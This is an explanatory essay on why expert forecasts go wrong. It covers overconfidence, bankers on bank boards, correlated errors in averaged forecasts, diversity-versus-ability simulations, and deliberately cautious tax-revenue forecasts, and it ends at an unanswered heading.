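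The finance chiefs could have done better simply by looking up that history. In the first survey of 2008, none of the 280 respondents gave a range that contained the following year's return, because the market crashed. Everyone missed in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

### What happens after a miss

Anyone this overconfident who keeps a record should quickly discover the problem and start giving wider ranges. A well-calibrated person who gives ten 90% ranges on unrelated questions would get five or fewer right only about once in 600 attempts.

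Kang and Kim (2022), in *The Fragility of Experts*, found that experts can react in the opposite way. Kang's university describes the experiments in CUHK Business School's *When Experts Become Liabilities*. In one experiment, 142 baseball fans and non-fans watched videos of pitches and predicted the outcomes. In another, 277 people, including 104 expert investors and some university students, judged start-ups from videos of their founders' presentations. The researchers told participants that they had done badly, then had them make more predictions.

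| | Overly precise before criticism | Overly precise after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| Novices | 22.4% | 13.2% |

These figures come from *Expertise as a Liability?*, an article from Rutgers, Kim's university. The experts were initially less overprecise than the novices, so expertise alone was not the problem. Criticism made the experts less careful, while it made the novices more careful.

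Kang and Kim propose that criticism threatens experts' sense of who they are, and that experts respond by trying to look more certain. Two further results fit this explanation. Criticism made experts more overprecise when it came from other experts or was based on actual outcomes, but not when it came from novices. Experts who first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them were less overprecise after criticism, perhaps because writing it reminded them that their worth did not depend on the task.

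The main weakness of the experiments is that everyone received the same bad feedback no matter how well they had done, so an expert who had done well had good reason to disbelieve it. Disbelief would explain why experts ignored the criticism, but not why they became more precise. Kang also acknowledges that some participants may have been frustrated or stopped trying.

Kang and Kim looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in 408 Major League Baseball games in which an umpire had ejected a player or coach. The umpires' calls after the ejections suggested that they had become more certain. This is weak evidence about forecasting, since arguing with a coach is different from learning that a prediction was wrong. The Duke survey is more relevant. When stock returns were lower than finance chiefs had projected, the chance that their next prediction would be overly precise rose by 26%.

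Boutros and colleagues, using the same survey, found that finance chiefs learn from their mistakes, but too little. When the actual return fell outside their forecast range, they widened their next range by about 2 percentage points, from about 12, and when it fell inside, they narrowed the next one.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kang and Kim looked only at disappointing returns. When Boutros and colleagues adjusted only for market volatility, they found that finance chiefs widened their next range by 33% after returns fell below the bottom of the previous one. The widening disappeared when the researchers adjusted for everything that respondents in the same quarter had in common. So it remains unclear whether bad news makes finance chiefs more cautious, and the claim that it makes them more overconfident rests mainly on the laboratory experiments.

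Even the more favorable result leaves finance chiefs badly overconfident. At 2 points per miss, they would need about 14 misses to widen a 12-point range to 40 points. In practice, they added 3 points after the first miss and progressively less after later ones, until by the ninth they added nothing. The quarter of finance chiefs who started out most overconfident widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overconfident quarter. Boutros and colleagues point out that someone with very firm beliefs would also adjust very little, even if they reasoned correctly from each new result.

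Experts may also misread the results. Kapons and Kelly (2022), in *Biased Inference due to Prior Beliefs*, found that stock analysts, economic forecasters and baseball umpires all interpreted new evidence in favor of what they already believed. Tetlock's hedgehogs similarly explained their failed forecasts as nearly right.

### When experience produces reliable judgment

Some experts do learn from experience, and Kahneman and a fellow psychologist, Gary Klein, tried to work out which ones. They had disagreed about expertise, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein studied skilled professionals who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices predict the outcome,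 and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those regularities. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the expert is right.

A regular environment can still involve chance. Collins's course notes, *Expertise*, count poker as regular, along with chess, because the same cards carry the same odds every time, even though a good player often loses a hand. Stock picking does not count, because prices probably already reflect any public sign of a coming rise. The second condition depends partly on the first. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that people need immediate and accurate feedback to learn from experience, and that only a predictable task can supply it. When a task is unpredictable, good decisions often turn out badly and bad ones well, so people learn the wrong lessons.

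Judging the risk of a rare disaster meets both conditions poorly. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at a plant at 1%, and another puts it at 5%. That fivefold difference could decide whether the plant should operate. The chance of ten years without an accident is 90% if the first engineer is right and 60% if the second is right. Ten accident-free years therefore favor the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. It would take about 73 such years to favor it by 20 to 1, and by then the plant would have different equipment and staff, so its early record would be weak evidence of its current risk.

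People who assess such risks can still have reliable intuition about parts of the problem. An engineer who has seen hundreds of pumps fail may recognize the warning signs. Someone who oversees a thousand similar plants, each with a 1% yearly risk of an accident, will see about ten accidents a year and can learn from them. But the engineer can't learn from pump failures alone how likely several failures are to combine into a disaster, yet long experience with the parts can make the engineer feel equally sure about the whole.

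Bank directors are in a similar position. They find out whether many individual loans are repaid, but often only years after approving them, and during a boom almost every borrower repays. Few directors have been on the board of a bank when it failed.

### Bankers on bank boards

In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016) studied whether having more bankers on a bank's board makes the bank safer. They followed 1,307 US community banks (small local lenders) from 1996 to 2012. They counted a director as a domain expert if the director's main professional experience was in banking. The other directors included lawyers and physicians.

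Across all the banks, the share of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with failure. But under great uncertainty, banks with a higher share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik identified three such situations: rapid asset growth, lending in unusual markets with very varied customers, and intense local competition. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), a summary from Almandoz's business school, gives real estate and construction as examples of the riskier lending.

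A banker's experience is also a poor guide in these situations. A fast-growing bank has many new borrowers with no history at the bank. Most of its loans are too recent to have gone bad, so its accounts can look healthy while it is making its worst decisions.

There could be a serious effect in the risky cases despite the lack of an overall link. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of banks are in calm conditions, where 2% fail regardless of who is on the board. Among the rest, 6% fail if they have few bankers on the board and 9% if they have many. The overall failure rates would be 2.4% for banks with few bankers and 2.7% for banks with many, a difference of about two failures among 650 banks, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Almandoz and Tilcsik's own summary, *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), gives the direction of the real effect, but neither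 it nor IESE's summary gives the size. Without the size, a bank can't tell whether replacing one banker on its board would matter much.

The link between having many bankers on the board and failure remained after Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for the board's variety, which might otherwise have explained it. Two boards can be equally varied but have different numbers of bankers, such as one with five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians and another with two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians. Almandoz and Tilcsik also adjusted for the fact that some kinds of bank are more likely than others to have many bankers on the board.

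But nobody assigned directors to banks at random, and no adjustment can fully make up for that. A bank planning to expand aggressively might recruit bankers to help, so the plan could explain both the bankers on its board and its failure. Most US bank failures in the period also came after the 2008 financial crisis, so the results may depend heavily on how boards handled one property boom.

The study also measured failures rather than forecasts, and a board could estimate its risks correctly but accept a higher chance of failure in return for higher profits. To show that bankers made a board's predictions worse, researchers would need to record what directors expected to happen to their loans and compare it with what happened.

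### Why a board might not correct its experts

Almandoz and Tilcsik's evidence about what went wrong in the boardroom came from interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. They drew three explanations from these interviews and earlier research.

The first is entrenched thinking. Experienced bankers have habits that worked in the past, and interviewees spoke of the "baggage" they bring from previous jobs. A banker who has made money on construction loans for 20 years may keep approving them after the market has changed. Bankers with similar careers will probably find the same loans reasonable, so adding them to the board does little to expose the mistake.

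Second, overconfidence spreads from one expert to another. One chief executive said that a board with many bankers would "reach for loans a little bit more" because the bankers trusted their own experience. Directors with a banking background tended to believe that almost any deal could work if structured properly. One described thinking "you know better" and making loans that the rest of the market had refused. Another banker may accept that reasoning without asking for the explanation a physician might want.

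The third is deference, where the other directors accept the experts' judgment instead of questioning it. Chief executives said directors had too much respect for colleagues with long banking careers to challenge them. The head of a bank with few bankers on its board said its directors were not afraid to object, because they weren't "stepping on anybody's toes." IESE's summary suggests that experts may also hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects them to know the answer, which would deprive the board of a warning.

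A calculation shows how much deference could matter. Suppose a board has ten directors, eight of them non-bankers, and each non-banker has a 20% chance of spotting a bad loan and objecting to it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 83%. Replacing three of them with bankers who see nothing wrong lowers that chance to 67%. If the remaining five also defer to the bankers, so that each has only a 5% chance of objecting, it falls to 23%. In this example, deference lowers the chance of an objection more than replacing the three non-bankers does. The calculation leaves out bad loans that only a banker would recognize, which are a good reason to have bankers on the board.

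Deference is understandable if people think, as McKenzie and colleagues' students did, that experts' ranges are far more reliable than anyone else's. It makes sense to defer to an expert's best guess, which is usually better, but it is a mistake to trust the expert's confidence as well. Some people are more wary of confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things through rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though not when the situation itself seemed very certain. A boom might similarly make directors less suspicious of a banker who is never in doubt.

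The interviews make these explanations plausible, but they don't show which caused banks to fail. The interviewees were describing boards in general, and people who know that many banks have just failed may remember overconfidence more readily than good advice. The best remedy also depends on the explanation. Encouraging non-bankers to speak up would reduce deference but wouldn't change what the bankers believe. Replacing some of the bankers could help with all three problems, but the board would lose what they know.

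### Boards with too little expertise

Banks can also have too few experts on their boards. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) updates a study of German banks in the 2008 and 2009 crisis and reports that research in many countries has linked competent boards to better bank performance. It also discusses Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank which had a liquidity crisis in March 2023 after a decade of poor governance. In 2015 the bank had appointed the head of the drug company Roche as vice chairman of its board.

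This is compatible with Almandoz and Tilcsik's results, because most of the boards in their sample had at least two bankers among an average of ten directors. Their study therefore provides little evidence about banks with no bankers on the board. The first few bankers may be valuable because no other director can assess the bank's loans, while a sixth may add little beyond more support for what the first five already think.

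*Is There a Doctor in the House?*, a Stanford study, followed 231 surgical-instrument start-ups and looked at professional users of the product who worked for them as inventors, executives or board members. Cotton (2017), in *Can too many experts hurt your venture?*, reports that these experts improved a company's chances up to a point, after which failure rates rose. The speaker in STVP's *What's the Sweet Spot for Experts?* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship center, puts the best share at about 40% of the team, explaining that a company with fewer experts loses sight of what customers need, while a team with more starts to settle on old ideas.

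According to the same talk, expert chief executives tend to choose safe ideas, whereas the bankers in Almandoz and Tilcsik's interviews took more risks. Both groups may have favored what was familiar, which for a banker in a property boom was another construction loan. The 40% figure comes from one industry where the experts were also the customers, so a bank has no particular reason to adopt it.

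## Why more experts can increase the error of an average

An organization can avoid deference to experts by collecting forecasts privately and averaging them. Averaging usually works well, as it did for the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the forecasts share, and hiring more experts of one kind gives their shared error more weight. The average can therefore get worse even if each new expert is more accurate than the generalists already on the team.

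### What averaging removes

Suppose several people forecast how many patients a hospital will admit each week. Each person's error has two parts. The first is bias, *b*, the amount by which forecasts from people of this kind are too high or too low on average over many weeks. The second varies from week to week around the bias, with a standard deviation of *s*. One person's expected squared error is *b*² + *s*², so someone with a bias of 6 patients and a standard deviation of 6 has an expected squared error of 36 + 36 = 72.

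The varying part of people's errors can also be partly shared. If nobody has heard about an outbreak at a local school, everyone's forecast will be too low that week. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 if the varying parts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

If everyone has the same bias, averaging leaves it unchanged. To find the variance of the rest, add up the *n* individual variances, each equal to *s*², and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different people, each equal to *rs*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

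*b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Only the last term, (1 − *r*)/*n*, shrinks as the group grows. With a bias of 6, a spread of 6 and a correlation of 0.5, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 72, and the average of five has 57.6. An unlimited number of forecasters would bring the error down only to 54.

Leaving bias aside, the formula also shows how many independent forecasters a group is worth. The average of *k* independent people has a variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated group gives the effective number of independent experts:

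*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Correlation of errors | 4 experts count as | 20 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from four experts to twenty adds the equivalent of about a third of one independent expert. The formula for this equivalence goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which called the upper limits on the equivalent number of independent experts "remarkably low."

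Correlated experts also look more certain as a group than they should, because the shared part of their errors doesn't show up as disagreement. Suppose ten experts' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Their forecasts will typically differ with a standard deviation of about 7. A manager who treats the experts as independent will divide 7 by √10 and conclude that the average is typically off by about 2.2. It is actually off by about 7.4, even before counting any bias. The decision scientist Anil Gaba warns in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten similar experts may be worth only two or three independent ones. He and his colleagues tested a way to account for this correlation when a seller has to order stock before knowing demand, and in some cases it raised expected profits by more than 20%.

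As long as the new experts have the same bias, spread and correlation as everyone else, the error given by the formula never rises with *n*, though the organization might waste money on their salaries.

### Why experts make the same errors

Experts in a field tend to have similar training and read the same reports. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model to find out which similarities matter most. In the model, each expert weights several pieces of information, adds them up and makes some random error. Two experts agree more closely if they use similar weights, if they make little random error, or if the pieces of information rise and fall together.

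Correlation between the pieces of information usually had the largest effect. Suppose one doctor relies mainly on a patient's temperature and another on a blood test. If the two measures nearly always rise together, the doctors will usually reach the same conclusion, even if they disagree about which matters more. Hiring someone with a different source of information is therefore more likely to help than hiring someone with a different philosophy who reads the same data as everyone else.

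Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball players, who judged the value of unnamed professional players from a few statistics. The average correlation between participants' judgments was 0.88 in the group that saw four closely related statistics and 0.61 in the group that saw five loosely related ones. The model had predicted 0.92 and 0.60, which is a good match, although each group had only a handful of people.

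Experts at work often agree this closely too. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual number of advertising pages, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling.

These numbers can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of experts, because they measure agreement between forecasts and the formula uses the correlation between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right. For example, anyone competent will predict more flu admissions in January than in July. In Broomell and Budescu's model, though, experts usually agreed far more than their accuracy alone required.

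Cooke (2025) measured this more directly in *Wisdom or Madness*, using 40 expert panels whose questions had known answers. For each answer, he recorded where the truth fell within the expert's own range of possibilities. If it fell near the top of one expert's range, it tended to fall near the top of the others' too, with an average correlation of 0.39. If we use that as a rough value for *r*, a panel of 17 experts, about the average size in his data, is worth about 2.3 independent ones.

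### How better forecasters can make an average worse

Adding experts can increase the error of a team's average when its members have different biases. Suppose a hospital's specialists overestimate admissions by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, while its generalists underestimate them by 4, with a standard deviation of 10. For simplicity, assume that their errors are independent apart from these biases. A specialist's expected squared error is 36 + 36 = 72 and a generalist's is 16 + 100 = 116, so each specialist is the better forecaster.

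The hospital starts with five of each and then hires five more specialists.

| Team | Bias of the average | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 specialists and 5 generalists | +1 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 specialists and 5 generalists | +2.7 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| The same 15 people, with each group averaged first and the two groups weighted equally | +1 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

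In the original team, the specialists' overestimates nearly cancel the generalists' underestimates, and the average is only 1 too high. After the hiring, specialists make up two thirds of the team, so the average is 2.7 too high. The larger team has less random error, which lowers the variance by 3.0, but the squared bias rises by 6.1. The average therefore gets worse even though the five new hires are among the team's better forecasters. Hiring five generalists instead would have lowered the error to 5.7.

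The specialists are still valuable. Five generalists alone would have an error of 36, and adding one specialist would cut it to 20.3. Each additional specialist would lower the error further until there were five, when it would be 7.8. A sixth would raise it to 8.0, and with fifty it would be 26.7.

The newcomers also bring useful information, but it gets the wrong weight in a plain average. If the hospital averages each group separately and then averages the two results, the error falls to 6.9, lower than before the hiring. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that a simple average is not always wise in this sense, but that some rule for combining forecasts, chosen in advance, always is. But to choose the right weights for a real panel, an organization has to estimate the members' biases.

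The conclusion reverses if the generalists overestimate admissions by more than the specialists do. Suppose the generalists' bias is +12 instead of −4. The original ten people then have an average bias of +9 and an expected squared error of 87.8. Adding the same five specialists lowers the bias to +8 and the error to 67.8.

In general, newcomers pull the average's bias toward their own. If the team's bias is *B*, the newcomers' is *b*, and the newcomers make up a share *w* of the enlarged team, the new bias is

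(1 − *w*)*B* + *wb*

Adding newcomers makes the forecast worse only if they move the team's average bias further from zero, and only if the increase in squared bias is larger than the reduction in variance. Their effect therefore depends on how they compare with the team's average, not with its individual members. People who were 6 too high made the forecast worse when they joined a team that was 1 too high, but improved it when they joined a team that was 9 too high.

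Tetlock's specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than outsiders did, so adding specialists to a team of outsiders would probably have made the team's average more accurate. But the errors of his hedgehogs, the experts with one big theory, partly canceled out, so adding hedgehogs from only one ideological camp could have made their average less accurate.

An organization usually can't tell from a single forecast which case applies, because it doesn't yet know whether its current average is too high or too low. Past forecasts can help if the same people tend to err in the same direction each time. If the direction of their errors changes from one question to the next, the error belongs in the formula's correlation, *r*, and correcting for past bias won't remove it.

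### Larger panels with known answers

Cooke also examined whether larger panels did better. The 698 experts on the 40 panels made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption. Every panel had at least ten experts, so the results can't show whether a panel of eight is better than one of three.

Each expert gave a low, middle and high value for each quantity, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the truth lay below it. Cooke used one measure of accuracy for the experts' uncertainty and another for their middle values.

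The measure of uncertainty, called statistical accuracy, tests calibration. An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, in each of the two middle intervals about nine times, and above the high value about once. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, differ from these proportions by at least as much as the expert did. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

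The other measure, mean absolute percentage error, is the distance between forecast and truth, divided by the truth and averaged over the questions. A forecast of 150 for something that turns out to be 100 is off by 50%. Cooke averaged the experts' middle values for each quantity and calculated the error of that average.

Larger panels tended to have better statistical accuracy but larger percentage errors. The same was true of panels whose members disagreed more about whether the truth was higher or lower than their middle values. Cooke found no strong relationships among these measures, and some of the weaker ones could be due to chance.

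Neither result shows what would happen if a given panel added one more person. Statistical accuracy here is the average of the members' individual scores, and a newcomer can't improve the others' scores if everyone answers separately. Larger panels may have attracted better-calibrated people, and they may also have worked on subjects where percentage errors tend to be larger.

Percentage errors are also extremely sensitive to a few wild answers. If nine experts correctly say 1 and a tenth says 1,000, the average is about 101, which is off by about 100 times the true value. In one of Cooke's cases, the true value was so small that the averaged forecast missed it by a factor of about 100 million. Larger panels are more likely to include someone whose answer ruins the average.

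The remedy may be to combine the answers differently instead of inviting fewer people. In an earlier analysis of 49 panels, including 22 smaller ones, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values produced an average error of 1,472 times the true value. The error fell to 3.8 times the true value when they pooled the experts' full probability distributions with equal weight and took the median, and to 2.2 times when they weighted experts by past performance. Taking the median helps because one extreme answer can move an average by any amount but barely moves the median of a large pool.

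Cooke concludes that organizations should look for better experts rather than more of them. His comparison of methods suggests that they should also stop taking plain averages of quantities that can differ by a factor of a thousand.

His data also give little evidence that agreement among experts is a sign of accuracy. In panels that were well calibrated overall, the better experts tended to be those whose ranges succeeded and failed on the same questions as their colleagues', but in poorly calibrated panels they tended to be those who differed from the rest. A client who doesn't yet know the answers can't tell which kind of panel it has hired.

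### Whether diversity can beat ability

People who argue for mixed teams often cite a stronger claim, that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers could beat a team of the best individual ones. The economist Lu Hong and the political scientist Scott Page reported this result in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

Their main evidence is a computer simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated a version of it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, using 2,000 points arranged in a ring. Each point had a random height from 1 to 100, which represented the quality of an answer. Each simulated problem solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. One with the steps 3, 7 and 10, for example, looked three points ahead and moved there if that point was higher, then did the same seven and ten points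 ahead. It kept cycling through its steps until none led to a higher point. In a team, the next member started where the last one got stuck, and the team stopped when nobody could find a higher point.

Over 1,000 random rings, teams of nine random problem solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best. The random team did better 97.6% of the time because the best problem solvers were too similar. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their three steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

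Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the result. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem nearly restated its assumptions. It assumes that no problem solver can always find the best answer alone, that all of them together always can, and that extra copies of the same solver add nothing. It follows directly that the full set beats any number of copies of its best member.

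The copies matter because the theorem compares teams drawn from a pool with unlimited duplicates. Thompson gives an example with six distinct problem solvers, one for each face of a die. A team of 50 chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six, while the best 50 results from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the best problem solver. Employers can't draw on unlimited copies of each applicant, so the theorem doesn't apply to hiring decisions. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. The counterexample depends on two answers being equally good, and ruling out such ties repairs the theorem.

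She also objected that randomness might explain the simulation's result better than diversity. When she built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, and their own simulations confirm Hong and Page's basic result.

But Grim and colleagues doubt that the simulation's best performers are experts. Because the heights are random, steps that work well on one ring are no more likely than others to work on the next, so the top performers are mostly lucky. A real expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind, so Grim and colleagues created smoother rings, where neighboring points have similar heights and a method that works well on one ring also works well on others. Teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams on these rings.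 *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

Even a sound version of the result would not apply directly to forecasting. The simulated team moves only when a member finds a higher point, so a poor member can waste time but can't make the answer worse. Everyone can also see at once which of two answers is better. When people average their forecasts, a bad forecast counts as much as a good one, and nobody can check which forecasts are good until the outcome is known.

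Page applies the argument to prediction as well, using a simpler piece of mathematics known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. In this theorem, diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

If two people forecast 90 and 110 and the answer is 104, their squared errors are 196 and 36, which average 116. Both forecasts are 10 away from their mean of 100, so their diversity, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. The squared error of the mean is 16, which is the average squared error minus the diversity (116 − 100).

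The equation is always true, but it doesn't mean that more diversity makes a forecast better. If the second person says 150 instead of 110, diversity rises from 100 to 900, but the squared error of the mean also rises, from 16 to 256, because the average individual squared error rises by more than diversity does. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticizes Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. Romaniega acknowledges that Page is more careful in a later book, which warns against choosing the most diverse group regardless of accuracy.

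In the hospital example, hiring five more specialists lowered both the average individual error and diversity. When the generalists underestimated admissions, diversity fell more (from 86.2 to 75.7) than the average individual error did (from 94 to 86.7), so the error of the average rose. The error of the average fell when the generalists overestimated admissions, because the average individual error dropped from 158 to 129.3 while diversity dropped only from 70.2 to 61.5.

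The best mix of forecasters also depends on the size of the group. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the majority should be the most accurate kind of forecaster in a small group, and the kind whose errors are least correlated with one another in a large group. Suppose one kind has an error variance of 36 and a correlation of 0.5, another has a variance of 64 and a correlation of 0.1, and neither is biased. The average of three forecasts from the first kind has an expected squared error of 24.0, compared with 25.6 for the second. In groups of four, the second kind has the lower error, at 20.8 against 22.5, and in groups of twenty its error is about half that of the first.

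## Where pessimistic forecasts come from

In the hospital example, specialists who overestimated admissions eventually made the team's average worse as more of them joined. Real specialists can share a bias like that, and outsiders often suspect those who study dangers of being too pessimistic. Expertise might cause the bias, if years of studying disasters make disasters seem more likely. It might also come from the job, where specialists can be blamed more for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, or from the kind of person who chooses the job. If the job is the cause, the same specialist could forecast more accurately under different rules.

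### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a heat wave is coming, and a hospital asks its emergency physician for a single number for how many extra beds it will need. The physician's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. A patient without a bed costs the hospital nine times as much as an empty bed.

Each extra bed saves 9 units of cost if a patient needs it and wastes 1 unit if nobody does, so a bed is worth adding if the chance that someone needs it is above 10%. The physician should stop at the number that demand has only a 10% chance of exceeding, which is the 90th percentile. On a bell curve, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, or 10 + 1.28 × 5 = 16.4. In general, if guessing too low costs *k* times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, the number with the lowest expected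 cost has a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of being high enough. When the costs are equal, that number is the median.

| Number reported | Chance that demand exceeds it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 19.9 |
| 16.4 | 10% | 8.8 |
| 22.8 | 0.5% | 12.9 |

Preparing 16.4 beds instead of 10 is a sound decision because it cuts the expected cost by more than half. But 16.4 is a misleading forecast, because the physician expects demand to be lower nine times out of ten. An official who reads it as a best guess will expect a much worse heat wave than the physician does. A manager who doesn't realize that the physician has already added 6.4 beds for safety might add another 6.4, which gives the 22.8 in the last row.

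Nobody needs to exaggerate a risk to justify a warning. If missing a flood does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should issue a warning whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 15% can say so, and the officials will still act. According to the weather scientists' guide that gives the Sahara example, hosted by CAWCR, an Australian research center, deliberately overforecasting a rare event is acceptable when missing it would be harmful, even if many false alarms result. Officials can get the same protection from honest probabilities if they set a low threshold for issuing warnings.

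The best forecast also depends on whether the forecaster is minimizing harm to the organization or to themselves. Suppose a shortage costs the hospital only twice as much as a surplus, but the physician will get nine times as much blame for a shortage. The best number is then about 12.2 for the hospital but still 16.4 for the physician's career. Unequal blame can also push forecasts down, for example if an AI researcher would rather seem too cautious about progress than too excited.

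### Tax forecasts that are too low

Government tax forecasts can be used to measure this kind of caution, because the actual revenue is known a year or so later. The cautious forecast is the low one, because a finance minister who overestimates revenue may face an embarrassing deficit, while one who underestimates it gets a surplus. Taxpayers may still lose from a surplus, since they paid more than the government needed for the services it provided.

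*Rationality of Direct Tax Revenue Forecasts under Asymmetric Losses* (Chatagny and Siliverstovs, 2013) compares budgeted with actual tax revenue in the 26 Swiss cantons, which are regions that set their own budgets. Most of the records run from 1944 to 2010. The average forecast was too low in every canton, by between 0.06% of actual revenue in Schaffhausen and 9.36% in Appenzell Innerrhoden. In three cantons (Appenzell Innerrhoden, Graubünden and Ticino), revenue fell short of the forecast in only 10% of years. The percentile rule predicts this rate for forecasters who consider an overestimate nine times as bad as an underestimate.

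But Chatagny and Siliverstovs worked out those costs from the errors, and a simple habit of guessing low would have produced the same 10%. So they also tested whether the forecasters had made good use of information such as their own past errors. At least 23 of the 26 cantons failed when the costs were assumed to be equal. Only ten failed in one version of the test that allowed for unequal costs. Unequal costs can explain much of the pattern, but some cantons also seem to have failed to make good use of the information they had.

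The bias almost disappeared when Chatagny and Siliverstovs looked at growth from one year's forecast to the next. In every canton, the average error in growth was half a percentage point or less. A steady safety margin would have this effect. If revenue rises from 100 to 105 and both forecasts are 8% too low, the forecasts rise from 92 to 96.6, which is also 5%. Anyone with the old accounts could have corrected for much of the margin, although forecasts for individual years would still have missed by several percent.

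Other official forecasters show similar caution. Chatagny and Siliverstovs cite earlier findings that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, systematically predicted larger budget deficits than occurred. For some countries, the errors implied that underestimating a deficit was up to three times as bad as overestimating it. Krol (2013) found that California's revenue forecasts looked biased by the usual tests and suggested that the reason might be that one kind of error had worse consequences than the other.

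The evidence from US states as a group is mixed. *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias* (2006) finds that state forecasters tend to underestimate revenue and that many rely on the same national economic forecasts, which could lead them to make the same errors. But according to *An empirical examination of bias in revenue forecasts by state governments*, 23 states underestimated revenue by only 0.5% between 1978 and 1987.

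The economy can also make a forecaster look cautious. The Tax Policy Center's *Beyond the Crystal Ball* reports that states generally underestimate revenue when the economy is expanding. In the slump of fiscal year 2009, half the states overestimated it by more than 10.2%, according to the Pew Center on the States. Arkansas collected more than it had forecast in every fiscal year from 2020 to 2024, by a total of $4.66 billion, or about 14% of what it received. Arkansas Advocates for Children and Families' *State Budget Revenue Forecasting* attributes this partly to conservative estimating. But a forecaster who failed to foresee one long recovery could also forecast too low for several years, so five low forecasts in a row are weaker evidence of deliberate caution than they seem.

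### Caution added at every stage

Estimates in large organizations usually pass through several people, and each may add some caution. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an accident at 2%, and then the team leader, the department head and the safety director each double it to be safe. The chance given in the final report is 16%, eight times the engineer's estimate, even though each reviewer's adjustment was defensible on its own.

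The Brier score exposes this poorly. If the engineer is right that the risk is 2%, a forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196 and a forecast of 16% has one of 0.0392. The second is twice as bad but still looks excellent next to the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A calibration check works better. Across 50 such forecasts, a 16% risk would produce about eight accidents and a 2% risk about one. If the true risk were 16%, the chance of seeing one accident or none would be less than 1 in 500.

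Caution can also build up inside a calculation. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying three uncertain factors, and for each uses a cautious value that has a 10% chance of being too low. If the factors are independent and similarly uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the result has only about a 1.3% chance of being too low, so an organization that wanted a 90th-percentile estimate gets one close to the 99th percentile.

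It is hard to find out who added the caution unless somebody kept the earlier numbers. In the Swiss cantons, revenue officers make a technical forecast, which goes to the finance minister, then to the rest of the government and finally to parliament. Most cantons publish only the final figure, so Chatagny and Siliverstovs couldn't tell at which stage it became too low. The simplest way to prevent caution from stacking is for everyone to pass on their best estimate and for the decision-maker to add a safety margin once.

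### Do weather forecasters exaggerate rain?

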